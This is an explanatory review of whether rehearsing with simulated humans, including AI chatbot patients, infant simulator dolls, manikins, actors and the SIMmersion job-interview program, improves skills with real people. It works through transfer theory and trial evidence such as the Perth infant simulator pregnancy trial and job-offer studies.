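# Does Practice with Simulated Humans Improve Skills with Real People?

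## Simulated humans and what counts as transfer

A simulated human is anything that stands in for the other person when a learner rehearses an encounter before having it with a real person. Medical students take histories from actors, resuscitation teams work on plastic manikins, teenagers take home dolls that cry at night, and sales students pitch to characters on a screen. Psychologists call it transfer when someone uses a skill learned in one setting in a different one. For this kind of training, the setting that counts is a meeting with a real patient, client, customer or child. Learners may get much better at the practice itself without doing any better in that meeting.

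The question has become more pressing because practice is now easier to arrange. Practice with an actor or a classmate takes up that person's time. As a result, according to *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training* (Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues, 2025), graduate students in mental health usually play clients for one another, often before any of them has seen a client, and the role-plays rarely resemble the people they will treat. Most of the team work at Google and one works at ReflexAI, a company that makes training simulations, so they have a stake in AI-based training. An AI role-play partner, meaning a simulated human whose words come from a large language model, is available at any hour and can repeat the same difficult opening many times.

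*Using AI to build confidence in health communication* (Carl, 2026) reports that pharmacy students at the University of Georgia practiced with four patients built on ChatGPT, each with its own personality and medication concerns. Afterwards, the students felt more confident in all seven areas of communication that the researchers asked about. *Closing the Gap Between Knowing and Doing*, an article from the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, reports that nearly 300 students in seven courses at The Chicago School have held practice therapy sessions with AI clients, including couples and families. One of the article's two authors brought the platform into the program, and the other helped calibrate the avatars. At Old Dominion University in Virginia, sales students pitch to an AI client, and the software grades them on dozens of points. Old Dominion reports that scores improve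 significantly within six or seven conversations. The three accounts cover students' confidence, course evaluations and the software's own grades, but not what happened to any real patient, couple or customer.

### Five kinds of simulated human

An infant simulator is a computerized doll that cries and records how its caregiver responds. Its sensors detect feeding, diaper changes, rocking and an unsupported head, and it stops crying when the caregiver provides the right kind of care. It does not detect anything else, such as singing, and it never smiles, falls ill or grows up.

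Clinical teams train on manikins, life-size models of a body. Simple ones have a chest that can be compressed. Elaborate ones breathe, have a pulse and show a heart rhythm on a monitor, and a technician in the next room changes these when the team gives a drug. Manikins respond well to physical treatment but hardly at all to speech, such as a nurse talking to a frightened patient, unless the technician replies through a loudspeaker.

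A standardized patient is a person, often an actor, who has learned to play a patient in the same way for every learner. The actor can notice a learner's tone of voice, hesitation or badly timed joke. The limits are partly physical, since an actor can pretend to be in pain but cannot produce an abnormal blood test or undergo a dangerous procedure. The actor also has to suppress some natural reactions to stay consistent from one student to the next.

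An author writes every line for a scripted virtual character in advance. The learner chooses a remark from a menu, or speaks and the software matches the words to one of the remarks the author foresaw. A good script can include a hidden trust score that rises and falls with the learner's choices, so the character may seem sensitive. The character gives a stock reply to any question the author didn't foresee, but the designers know exactly which choice leads to which reaction.

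An AI role-play partner works from a written description of a character and composes its replies during the conversation, so it can answer any sentence. In The Chicago School's family scenarios, each avatar also responds to the other avatars, so that a teenager reacts after a parent's criticism. A text-only version receives words, but not the long pause or the glance at the clock that came before them. Georgia's first chatbots were text-only, and a newer version accepts speech. Researchers have also measured differences between what such programs say and what real people say.

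Some simulations don't fit neatly into one category. AAMFT once offered a simulation in which improvisation actors voiced and animated avatars live, which amounts to a standardized patient who appears as an avatar.

### The outcome ladder

Suppose Ana, a pharmacy student, practices with chatbot patients for three weeks. A study could look for results in five places. The first is Ana's own opinion, such as whether she now feels able to explain side effects. The second is her score in the simulator, which rises from 60 to 85 points out of 100 on the software's checklist. The third is her conversation with an actor who plays a patient collecting a blood thinner, rated by an examiner who does not know how she practiced. The fourth is her behavior with real patients, such as whether recordings at the counter of her first job show her asking what else they are taking. The fifth is the benefit to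 those patients, such as whether they take their tablets correctly and fewer of them bleed.

A program can succeed on one rung and fail on the next. Learners' opinions are the easiest result to collect but a poor guide to the others. Baldwin, Ford and Blume (2017), in *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, remark that in their own training sessions people expect to transfer far more than they do, and Lawrence and colleagues cite research in which the vast majority of therapists rate themselves well above average. Still, *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management*, a review of workplace research for teachers of writing, lists several studies in which people with higher self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a particular task, later used more of their training. But it also describes a study by Vancouver and Kendall (2006) in which students preparing for tests planned less study,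 reported doing less and performed worse at times when their own self-efficacy was higher. A program that raises Ana's confidence faster than her skill could leave her less prepared.

Even two measures on the first rung can give conflicting results. Merla (2026), in *AI-assisted virtual patient simulation and communication self-efficacy in healthcare professions students*, randomly assigned 56 students in Italy to a course with a voice-based ChatGPT patient or to one with traditional role-play. A week later, the ChatGPT group reported clearly higher self-efficacy in communication than the role-play group, but no less apprehension about communicating.

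A trainee's score in a simulator depends partly on how the simulator grades. Old Dominion's software took points off a marketing professor because he had not named the company he worked for, and a student who learns always to give the name will score higher without necessarily selling better. Scores also depend on the partner, so a score earned with one does not simply carry over to another. Yanagita and Uehara (2026), in *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient*, had 48 Japanese medical students interview both a typed AI patient and a human one about depression and appendicitis. Specialists rated the students higher with the human (23.9 points against 22.7), although the students rated their own engagement in history taking higher with the AI. The AI patient's lack of nonverbal cues may explain part of the gap in the specialists' ratings.

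Good performance in training may not carry over fully to the job, where the stakes are different. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management* describes a study by Herold and colleagues (2002) that followed novice pilots from a flight simulator into the cockpit. Emotional stability seemed to make no difference in the simulator but a considerable difference in the air. Trainees who had done well early on and were emotionally stable needed 9.4 fewer hours (17%) to earn a license. Those who had done well but were less stable did only a little better than colleagues who had struggled in the simulator. Grossman and Salas (2011) report the same kind of loss for workplace training in general, citing a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Arthur and colleagues (2003), which found that effects shrink substantially between tests of learning and later behavior at work.

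The last step can fail for reasons unrelated to Ana, such as when she explains the blood thinner perfectly but the patient can't afford it.

A poor result low on the ladder also doesn't rule out a good one higher up. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team in which some players practiced 15 fastballs, 15 curveballs and 15 change-ups in that order, while others faced the same 45 pitches mixed together. The players who practiced one type of pitch at a time hit better in practice, but those who faced mixed pitches hit better in games. If the same is true of conversations, a simulator that varies its patients could teach better even though it keeps practice scores low.

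### What theories of transfer predict

Modern research on transfer starts with Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who in 1901 challenged the belief that study strengthens the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. They had people guess the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, until their guesses improved. When the same people were tested on other shapes, the improvement was smaller. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. These elements could include habits of thought. For example, someone who has noticed that he guesses too low on rectangles can apply the same correction to a triangle. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) gives a later and starker case, in which a student learned through a huge amount of practice to recall very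 long strings of digits but could still recall only about seven letters.

On this theory, Ana should carry over to the pharmacy whatever her conversations with the chatbot and the customer have in common, such as the order of her questions and her plain-language account of what a blood thinner does. Typed practice should do little for her eye contact. But the shared elements are hard to identify in advance, and the National Academies' *Transfer* (1994) points out that it is circular to observe transfer first and then infer which elements must have been identical. Singley and Anderson (1989) avoided this problem by listing the elements first for three computer text editors. They described the skill of editing in 107 rules, counted which rules the programs shared, and predicted quite well how much learning one program would help with another. A comparable list for breaking bad news would be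 far harder to write.

The theory also applies to fidelity, or how closely a simulation matches the real thing. Psychological fidelity, which means matching the cues a learner has to notice and the decisions that follow from them, may matter more than copying the look of a task. The National Academies describe an experiment in which three groups of soldiers learned a 92-step procedure equally well on a real control panel costing $11,000, a simulator costing $1,000, or cardboard mock-ups and photographs. A lifelike face on a virtual patient might therefore help a lot with learning to spot distress but not at all with memorizing a list of questions.

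Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford's 1988 model of transfer has three inputs: the trainee's characteristics, the design of the training, and the work environment, which includes support from supervisors and the chance to use the skill. The model also divides transfer into generalization (using the skill in situations unlike the training) and maintenance (still using it months later). A simulated human is part of only one input, the design. The model therefore implies that the same chatbot could succeed in one pharmacy and fail in another where the manager allows ninety seconds per customer, so a disappointing result on the fourth rung would not by itself show that the chatbot was at fault. Later research supports the emphasis on surroundings, at least in part. Baldwin and colleagues report that supervisors' support and a trainee's conscientiousness both predict transfer, and that most such predictors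 matter more for open skills. QIC-WD (2022), a US center concerned with the child-welfare workforce, defines open skills as those that leave people freedom in how they perform them, and closed skills as those that people should perform identically each time. Conversation is about as open as a skill can be, whereas chest compressions are nearly closed.

Researchers had meanwhile spent a century disagreeing about whether transfer is common or rare. Barnett and Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that the two sides were comparing different kinds of transfer. Near transfer means using a skill in a similar situation and far transfer means using it in a very different one, but a situation can be similar in some respects and different in others. Their framework has nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance,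 and how much the learner must remember unprompted. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (such as typing or speaking). A second chatbot conversation the next morning is near to Ana's practice in almost every respect. A conversation with a worried customer six months later is near in knowledge but far in place, time, purpose and modality. A single number therefore can't describe how well simulated practice transfers, and two trials may reach opposite results because one tested farther transfer than the other.

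Practice can also do harm. The National Academies define negative transfer as any decline in learning or performing a second task that results from having learned the first. Charles Osgood's 1949 model placed the risk in situations where old cues require new responses, and Fisk and colleagues (1991) showed how practice can increase it. Their participants searched lists for words in a given category, such as birds, over ten sessions, until the search became automatic. When the experimenters then made the old targets words to ignore, performance fell markedly. A simulated human could cause a similar problem if it seems realistic but doesn't react as a real person would. For example, if a simulated patient admits to suicidal thoughts whenever a learner asks directly, the learner may come to accept a first "no" as true, even from a real patient who is guarded.

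How much this matters in practice is less clear. The National Academies cite a review by Holding (1976), who judged that most practical transfer is positive and that negative transfer appears mainly when people fail to tell two situations apart. In motor skills, the harm was often small and disappeared with further practice, which is less reassuring when that practice is on real patients.

### Reading the results of a trial

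Suppose 200 pharmacy students join a trial of chatbot practice, and the outcome is whether they pass a test conversation with an actor. *Randomization* means choosing by chance which students practice. If 80 of the 200 have worked in a shop, each group of 100 will include roughly 40 of them, and the groups will also be about equal on traits that nobody recorded. Without randomization, the keen students would volunteer for practice and then pass because they were keen.

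Researchers sometimes have to randomly assign whole schools, because students who practice can share tips with classmates who don't. With this method, called *randomization by group*, a study of 20 schools with 10 students each could assign 10 schools to practice and 10 to the comparison. The results are less precise than if students were assigned individually, because students at the same school resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, those 200 students give only about as much precision as 105 students assigned individually.

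In a *waitlist control*, the comparison group gets the same training later. For example, out of two hundred students, half start in January, everyone takes the test in February, and the other half start in March. This is fair to the participants, but it compares practice with no practice, so it cannot show whether practicing with a chatbot works better than practicing with a classmate for the same number of hours.

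Some students will never open the program. An *intention-to-treat* analysis still counts them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose the practice group has 100 students, and 55 of the 80 who used the chatbot pass, along with 5 of the 20 who did not use it. The intention-to-treat pass rate is 60%. Dropping the 20 would raise it to 69%, but only by removing students who were perhaps less diligent to begin with.

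If 40 of the 100 students on the waitlist pass, the difference is 20 percentage points. A different 200 students would have given a slightly different figure, and a *confidence interval* shows that uncertainty. The 95% interval here is about 6 to 34 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. If an interval includes zero, the result is consistent with practice having no effect.

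The same result can be reported as a ratio. *Relative risk* is one proportion divided by the other, here 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. Statisticians use the word "risk" even when the event is welcome. An *odds ratio* divides one group's odds, its passes per failure, by the other's. The odds are 60 to 40 (1.5) in the practice group and 40 to 60 (about 0.67) on the waitlist, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Readers who take this to mean "more than twice as likely" will overestimate the effect of the training. The two measures are nearly equal when events are rare. If an event happens to 2 people in 100 in one group and 1 in 100 in the other, the relative risk is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

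Researchers often compare scores using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If one group averages 75 points and the other 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Merla found a d of 1.18 for self-efficacy, from a difference of 5.74 points on the questionnaire, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.9. With only 28 students in each group, the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 1.76, so the true effect on students' confidence could be anywhere from medium to very large.

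## Infant simulators and practice for parenthood

Between 2003 and 2006, school nurses in Perth, Western Australia, sent 1,267 girls aged 13 to 15 home for a weekend with an infant simulator. This was part of Virtual Infant Parenting, a course adapted from the American program Baby Think It Over and aimed mainly at discouraging early motherhood. Researchers then followed the girls through medical records until they turned 20. In 2016, Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues reported in *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy* that these girls were more likely to become pregnant than 1,567 others who had only the standard health lessons.

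Pregnancy is an outcome far removed from a simulator score, but the trial is an odd test of transfer. The girls practiced feeding, changing and settling a baby, and the researchers counted how many girls became pregnant. A girl who had a baby at 18 and used every one of those skills to care for it would still count as a failure of the program. The girls mainly had to carry over an intention to avoid pregnancy for now and the resolve to act on it. Job-interview simulators are a more ordinary case, since the learner rehearses the conversation that is supposed to produce the job offer.

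### The program in Perth

The doll was one part of a six-day course. *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* (Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) describes four 40-minute sessions that a nurse held with four or five girls at a time. The first covered contraception, infections, drugs and nutrition, and a local doctor took part where one was available. In the second, the nurse introduced parenthood and the girls planned who would help them. In the third, usually on a Friday, the nurse showed them how to care for the doll, and each girl named hers and took it home. The girls also worked through a reference book and watched a 30-minute documentary in which four teenage mothers talked about the joys and difficulties of parenthood.

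For the next 64 hours the doll cried and fed like a six-week-old baby, on the same schedule for every girl. It responded only to the girl who wore the matching bracelet, so she could not leave the night feeds to her mother. On Monday the nurse went through a printout of how long the doll had cried and how the girl had handled it, discussed contraception again, and gave her a certificate of achievement. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of the nurse, doctor, film, book and doll.

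Fifty-seven of the 66 eligible schools took part. A researcher who did not know which school was which used a table of random numbers to assign 28 to the program and 29 to the control group. The team randomized schools rather than individual girls because girls in pilot studies had reportedly held sleepovers while looking after the dolls, which would have exposed any control girls there to part of the program.

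The researchers searched Western Australia's linked birth, death and hospital records every three months, so the follow-up did not depend on questionnaires. Around a third of teenage abortions took place in clinics that did not report to the hospital system, so the team collected records from those clinics too. It expected to find more than 95% of the births and abortions in the state, but could not track miscarriages or pregnancies among girls who had moved away.

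### Births, abortions and relative risk

The paper's abstract reports that 97 girls in the program group had at least one birth and 113 had an abortion as their first pregnancy event. These counts can be added without counting anyone twice, because a girl who had an abortion at 16 and a baby at 19 appears only in the abortion count. The analysis used only each girl's first pregnancy, according to GetDoc's *Baby doll simulators may actually increase teen pregnancy rates*, a repost of a review by the British health service's website NHS Choices. Barclay (2016), in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, gives totals of 210 pregnancies in the program group and 168 in the control group, which are exactly the sums of births and abortions. The raw risks can be calculated from these counts.

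| First pregnancy ended in | Program (1,267 girls) | Control (1,567 girls) | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 97 (7.7%) | 67 (4.3%) | 1.79 |
| Abortion | 113 (8.9%) | 101 (6.4%) | 1.38 |
| Either | 210 (16.6%) | 168 (10.7%) | 1.55 |

Some press reports, such as Quartz's *Why are these creeptastic dolls making girls want to have their own*, gave 8% and 4% as the shares of girls who got pregnant, but those figures count only births.

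Before adjustment, girls in the program were 1.55 times as likely to become pregnant as girls in the control group, a gap of almost 6 girls in every 100. Brinkman and colleagues then adjusted for group differences in social background, schooling, family type, sexual experience, experience with babies, distress, drinking and smoking. The relative risk fell to 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67), so adjustment removed about a third of the excess. Applied to the control group's rate of 10.7%, the adjusted ratio means roughly 4 extra pregnancies per 100 girls, with an interval from 1 to 7. A second analysis, which also accounted for when each pregnancy happened, gave almost the same ratio, 1.35.

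### Were the two groups alike?

The researchers assigned schools at random, but the girls chose whether to join after learning which group their school was in. In the program schools, 1,267 of the 2,177 girls approached took part (58%), compared with 1,567 of 3,510 in the control schools (45%). To take part, a girl and one of her parents both had to sign a form giving the researchers access to her hospital and abortion records. Girls in the program schools got a weekend with the doll in return, which Brinkman and colleagues thought was itself an incentive. Girls in the control schools got at most a chocolate frog or a movie ticket.

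Girls in the program came from poorer families than girls in the control group, had done less well at school and more often had some experience of looking after a baby (59% against 52%). But Barclay's figures also show that the control group looked riskier in two ways, since more of those girls had ever drunk alcohol (54% against 39%) or had sex (18% against 15%).

The main published criticism of the simulator trial comes from Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019), in *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*. They tested ten baseline traits and found that six differed significantly between the groups (p < 0.05), five of them at p < 0.0001. In an acupuncture trial that had randomized patients individually, the same check found a significant difference in only one of about twenty traits, and that one was borderline. Bolzern and colleagues concluded that recruitment to the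 simulator trial was biased, and they criticized NHS Choices for praising its design.

Girls at the same school resemble each other, and Bolzern and colleagues' test allowed for this by using the trial's planning assumption, made for pregnancies, that 2% of the variation lies between schools. But family income surely varies more than that from school to school, since schools draw on different neighborhoods. If the true figure for social background were 20%, the correction would have to be more than five times as large. The program group did start out poorer, but some of that imbalance may therefore come from an unlucky draw of 57 schools rather than from the way girls signed up.

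Thornton, Fadl and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding biased exclusions in cluster trials*, suspected that teachers had steered the girls they thought most at risk into the program. This guess fits poorly with the protocol, because nurses and research staff did the recruiting and were supposed to invite every eligible girl. It also fits poorly with the lower share of program girls who had ever had sex. A simpler possibility is that a weekend with a doll appeals most to girls who already like the idea of a baby. Neither the protocol nor the NHS Choices review includes how much a girl wanted a baby in its list of traits to adjust for.

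Suppose that wanting a baby doubles a girl's chance of a teenage pregnancy, and that a fifth of the control group wanted one. For this hidden difference to explain the full 1.36, about 63% of the program group would have had to want a baby, which is hard to believe. But if 32% did, the lower end of the confidence interval would fall to 1, and the result would be consistent with no effect.

The study's planning estimate also counts against a large effect. To work out how many girls they needed, Brinkman and colleagues used health department records for girls of the same age and postcodes, and expected 16.8% of the control group to have a recorded pregnancy. The program group's rate was close to that estimate, at 16.6%, while the control group's was well below it, at 10.7%. The comparison is rough because pregnancy rates may have fallen in the meantime and volunteers are seldom typical. Still,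 one would expect these results if the program had no effect and the control schools happened to enroll girls at unusually low risk.

Bolzern and colleagues proposed collecting every girl's consent before the schools were randomly assigned. Thornton and colleagues proposed counting pregnancies among all girls in the schools, whether or not they took part, as was done in SHARE, a trial of school sex education. SHARE found 300 conceptions per 1,000 girls with the new lessons and 274 without, a difference of 26 with an interval from −33 to 86. That result is disappointing but hard to dispute. The Perth team could not have copied SHARE's method because the ethics committees required signed consent before anyone could look up a girl's records. Collecting consent early would also have been awkward, because recruitment lasted two years in most schools.

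The evidence that the program failed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 25% fall in pregnancies. If the program had really caused a fall that large, the program group would have needed about 1.8 times the control group's underlying risk, beyond the differences already adjusted for, to produce the observed 36% rise. Other research also gives reason to expect no benefit. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Playing with dolls*, an emergency physician's review of the trial, cites a Cochrane review of 53 randomized trials in which only programs that combined education with the promotion of contraception seemed to help.

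Brinkman's team concluded in their paper that the program "did not reduce the risk of pregnancy" and described the estimates as "suggesting" a higher risk. In the press release, carried in Scimex's *BRIEFING ALERT* (2016), Brinkman said without qualification that the risk "is actually increased". The release also says that taking social background and schooling into account had no effect on the findings. Adjustment did leave the direction of the result unchanged, but it reduced the size by a third.

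The dolls' manufacturer also objected, saying in a statement printed by Bustle that the trial had tested the researchers' "adaptation" and so showed nothing about its own product. This is partly right, because the researchers had rewritten the workbook and added the film. But according to the protocol, the doll was the company's own Original RealCare model. Quartz wrongly reported that the Perth schools had used another make.

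### Why might the program have backfired?

Barclay reports that Brinkman and colleagues took two possible explanations from earlier studies, which would apply if some of the rise was real. Some girls may have thought a real baby would be easier than the doll, and others may have enjoyed the attention the doll brought them.

Some evidence supports the first idea. Vesper, who covered the trial for the news site SciDev.Net, describes earlier research in which girls who struggled with the doll still believed that their own baby would be easier to look after. Exposure to the doll also slightly increased the number who planned to have children later in life. This does not show that the belief leads to pregnancies, and a girl who wants children one day may not want one at 17. But the mechanism is plausible. If a simulator is harder to look after than a real baby, or just visibly artificial, a learner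 can blame the simulator for the unpleasant weekend.

The support for enjoyment as an explanation is more indirect. According to Quartz, the girls told the researchers that they had felt engaged and had got on well with the person who ran the course, but this doesn't link liking the course to becoming pregnant. Julie Quinlivan, a professor at the University of Notre Dame Australia, wrote the commentary that *The Lancet* printed alongside the trial. She suspected that girls who become teenage mothers idealize parenthood and that the dolls may encourage this. She said a doll cannot "convey the effects of a real child".

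Quinlivan also pointed out that the program left out boys, and that teenage pregnancy often follows from hardship long before the age of 15. Both are good reasons to expect little effect from a weekend with a doll, but neither alone explains a rise in pregnancies. The boys around the control girls had no training either, and hardship could explain the rise only if the program group had experienced more of it, which depends on who signed up.

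Another possibility is that practice with the dolls made the girls more confident that they could care for a baby, as rehearsing a task tends to do, and that this confidence undermined the program's attempt to deter pregnancy. A girl who settles a crying doll at three in the morning, two nights running, and receives a certificate on Monday might reasonably decide that she would cope. This is conjecture, but the trial gathered data that could test it. The dolls recorded how long they cried and how the girls treated them, and the girls filled in questionnaires four weeks and six months later. If confidence were the cause, the girls whose dolls cried least should have gone on to have the most pregnancies.

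### Other programs for teenagers

Earlier studies of the dolls mostly measured only teenagers' attitudes and self-reported behavior. Some found a shift in attitudes and others found none. The Perth program had a pilot in 1997 with 300 participants aged 14 and 15 whom the organizers considered high-risk. Up to three months later, the participants were enthusiastic, remembered the content well and leaned towards delaying pregnancy. The pilot succeeded on the first rung of the outcome ladder, but the trial that followed gives good reason to distrust such a result as a forecast of behavior over the next five years.

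Brinkman and colleagues knew of only one earlier evaluation that had tracked pregnancies. For a thesis, Hillman followed 221 students for three to five years and concluded that Baby Think It Over had delayed pregnancy by up to a year. But she could not track abortions, and in Perth 214 of the 378 first pregnancies (57%) ended in abortion. A study that counts only births may therefore miss more than half of pregnancies.

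A later Swedish program aimed to inform students rather than deter them. Höglund, Janeslätt and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 108 students aged 16 to 21, of both sexes, with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, to take the course first or wait. The course included 13 weeks of classes and three days and nights with a doll set to be hard to care for, according to *Preliminary Evaluation of the Step‐by‐Step Parenting Program* (Feldman, Cappon and colleagues, 2025). Students who took the course reported knowing more about parenting and had more realistic attitudes to it than those still waiting. Realistic attitudes are a fairer goal for a doll than fewer pregnancies, since a student who learns what a baby involves may sensibly decide for or against having one. However, the results are self-reported and come from the 91 students included in the analysis. The dolls also recorded how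 well each student cared for them, but the researchers did not present those data.

### Teaching infant care with a doll

Feldman and colleagues tested transfer in the ordinary sense by teaching people skills on a doll and then watching them use those skills on a baby. The learners were two expectant mothers in Canada with intellectual disabilities, whom the paper calls Wendy and Sara. Parents with such disabilities lose custody of newborns more often than almost any other parents, sometimes without evidence of neglect, so showing competence early matters a great deal to them.

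An educator visited each woman at home once or twice a week for about two hours. Both women asked for the doll to stay switched off. At the start of each visit, the woman tried a task such as a sponge bath without help, and the researchers scored her attempt against a checklist. The checklist for cradle cap (a scaly rash on the scalp) has ten steps, from rubbing in a little oil to combing the hair. The educator then went over what the woman had done well, demonstrated the steps she had missed, and had her try again with prompts and praise. This coaching gave the women far more feedback than the girls in Perth got from one printout on a Monday morning.

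Two participants were too few for a control group, so the educators started training on different skills at different times, a method called a multiple-baseline design. If the score for each skill stays low until training on that skill begins and then rises, the training is the most likely cause. Across skills, the women performed 31% of steps correctly before training and 79% during it. After training, they scored 82% with the doll and 85% with their own babies. Wendy's sponge bath score rose from 57.5% before training to 95% with the doll and 86% with her baby afterwards. Sara's rose from 51% to 81% with the doll and 84% with her baby.

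The figures for sponge baths, and for dressing in Sara's case, are better evidence because that training began before the birth. Wendy was still learning ear and nose care after her baby arrived, and Sara learned to treat cradle cap entirely after the birth, so both also had a real baby to learn from. Sara's educator scored her, and an assistant who knew which phase she was watching scored Wendy. But independent observers who did not know the phase rechecked 42% of the attempts and agreed on 90% of the steps. Feldman earns fees for training workers in the program, though he took none for this study.

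The women seem to have learned almost as well on the doll as they would have on a baby. In an earlier study by Feldman's group, 11 mothers with intellectual disabilities learned similar skills on their own babies, and their scores rose from 58% to 90%. A learner can also bathe a doll several times in a row, which could upset a baby. Three times Sara forgot to check the temperature of the water and the educator had to step in, but because she was using a doll, she could learn from the mistake without endangering a baby.

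It is less clear whether the babies were better off, because the checklists measure the mother's actions, not the child's behavior or development. Both families still had custody more than 13 months after the births, but they had kept receiving training and other support, and there is no similar family without the program to compare them with.

A switched-off doll was enough, which fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements. Supporting a head, testing the water and patting a scalp dry involve the same movements with a doll as with a baby, and none of them requires the doll to cry. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a cheaper doll with lifelike skin and weight would work just as well for such tasks. Each of the programmable dolls in Perth cost about 1,800 Australian dollars with its accessories, so the saving would be considerable.

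Reading a baby's signals is a different skill, and a doll must produce signals for anyone to practice or test it. *Fathers’ sensitive parenting enhanced by prenatal video-feedback*, a randomized trial with expectant fathers, used the same brand of doll to measure skill rather than teach it. The training group received video feedback based on ultrasound images of their unborn children, while the control group got phone calls about the pregnancy. Before the birth, researchers filmed each man looking after the doll as if it were his own child, in a room with an internet-connected computer as a distraction. They filmed the fathers again after the birth, so the trial did not rely on the doll alone to show that the training had worked.

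## Job-interview simulators and real job offers

Virtual Reality Job Interview Training is a computer program in which job seekers practice with Molly Porter, a scripted hiring manager at a fictional company called Wondersmart. Despite its name, it runs on an ordinary computer screen. The company SIMmersion developed it for people with disabilities and others who struggle in interviews. Unlike the girls in Perth, its users want the outcome that the researchers count, which is a job offer. Job offers also rank high on the outcome ladder because they depend on a real interviewer's decision.

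### How the simulator works

The learner first fills in an application for one of eight jobs, such as stock clerk, and the program uses it to choose Molly's questions. Smith (2025), in *Improving Employment and Reducing Recidivism among Prison Offenders*, gives the example of a learner who reports a conviction, which Molly may then ask about. After each question, the learner says aloud one of several replies shown on the screen, and speech recognition software identifies it. Molly is played by an actor in video footage, and her reactions depend on the difficulty level, the conversation so far and how well the two are getting on. She is friendly on the easy level, direct on the medium one and stern on the hard one. An inappropriate answer changes her manner and her later questions.

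During the interview, an on-screen coach gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A transcript then marks good answers in green and bad ones in red, with an explanation for each. For instance, a learner who calls his assault conviction "just a misunderstanding" reads that he sounds as if he has not learned from his past. The program also scores the interview from 0 to 100, and anyone who reaches 90 gets the simulated job. In the school and prison trials, learners did three to five easy interviews, then three to five medium ones, and spent the rest of their time on hard ones. Each interview takes about 25 minutes.

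### The early trials

Matthew Smith, a professor of social work at the University of Michigan, led the trials that measured employment. The early ones were small. In *Job Offers to Individuals With Severe Mental Illness*, Smith, Fleming and colleagues (2015) followed up people with mental illness, including veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, six months after two trials with waitlist controls. Of 39 people who had used the simulator, 20 (51%) had received a job offer, compared with 3 of 12 (25%) who had not used it. This unadjusted difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability, diagnosis and time since the last job, the odds ratio was 9.64 (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 62.92), compared with 3.2 from the raw counts.

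By then, the groups were no longer the ones formed by random assignment. After the trial, six people on the waitlist used the simulator, and the researchers counted the five they could still reach as trainees. That left a comparison group of people who had passed up the training, perhaps because they were less eager to find work. The researchers repeated the analysis without the five and still found an advantage for trainees, but the five belonged in the comparison group, and this analysis still left them out of it.

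However, the comparison group seems to have been looking for work too. Its members went to 4.4 real interviews on average and the trainees to 2.6, so the trainees got more offers from fewer interviews. We would expect this if the simulator improved their interviewing, but they may also have gone to fewer interviews because people stop once they have a job.

Trainees who completed more practice interviews were more likely to get a job offer, which could be due to the practice or to their determination. Faster improvement in simulator scores did not predict offers. Learners' opinions were again unreliable, since 69% of trainees agreed that the simulator had helped them get a job, but only 51% had been offered one.

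Two other follow-ups gave similar results with even fewer people. In a trial of 32 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, the odds ratio for a job offer was 8.73. However, *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*, a systematic review, rated that trial at high risk of bias. Shenk, Krantz and Shattuck (2022) describe a follow-up of 23 autistic adults in *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Programs, Models, and Strategies*, a review for the US Department of Labor. Of those who had trained, 53% had accepted a job or volunteer position, compared with 25% of the others.

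### Autistic students

SIMmersion later produced a version for autistic students, with two new hiring managers and training in ten interview skills. According to *Mixed methods implementation evaluation of virtual interview training for transition-age autistic youth*, 24 autistic young people and 21 adults, including parents and teachers, had suggested changes to the original. Smith, Sherwood and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Interview Training for Autistic Transition-Age Youth*, tested the new version in five high schools with 71 students aged 16 to 26. They randomly assigned 48 to the simulator plus their school's usual job preparation and 23 to the usual preparation alone. Teachers ran the simulator sessions, and the trainees averaged 15 virtual interviews, or about three and a half hours of practice.

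The trainees improved more than the other students in mock interviews, though their self-efficacy did not rise any faster. Shenk and colleagues, who found no major flaws in the trial's methods, report that six months later 12 of the 48 trainees (25%) and none of the 23 others had a competitive job, meaning one on the open market. When the researchers counted jobs of any kind, the figures were 42% and 30%, and the difference was not significant. So 17% of the trainees and 30% of the comparison group had only some other kind of work. Part of the gain may therefore have come from trainees getting better jobs rather than from more of them finding work, though better jobs would still be a worthwhile result.

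### Supported employment and a subgroup found afterwards

A trial in Chicago was a harder test of the simulator because every participant was already getting expert help. They were clients of an agency that offers individual placement and support, a program in which specialists help people with serious mental illness find ordinary jobs quickly and keep them. *An RCT of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training* (2022) reports that 23 of 54 people who also used the simulator found a job within nine months (43%), compared with 10 of 36 who did not (28%). The difference of 15 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% interval from about −5 to 34). The researchers had planned for 160 participants, but recruitment was slow and then the pandemic began.

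The trainees' interview skills improved. Raters who did not know which participants had trained watched videos of mock interviews and scored eight skills, for a total between 8 and 40. The trainees' average rose from 25.6 to 27.4, while the comparison group's barely changed (d = 0.33). The improvement did not extend to conversation in general, as the trainees got no better at role-played conversations with a new neighbor or a landlord.

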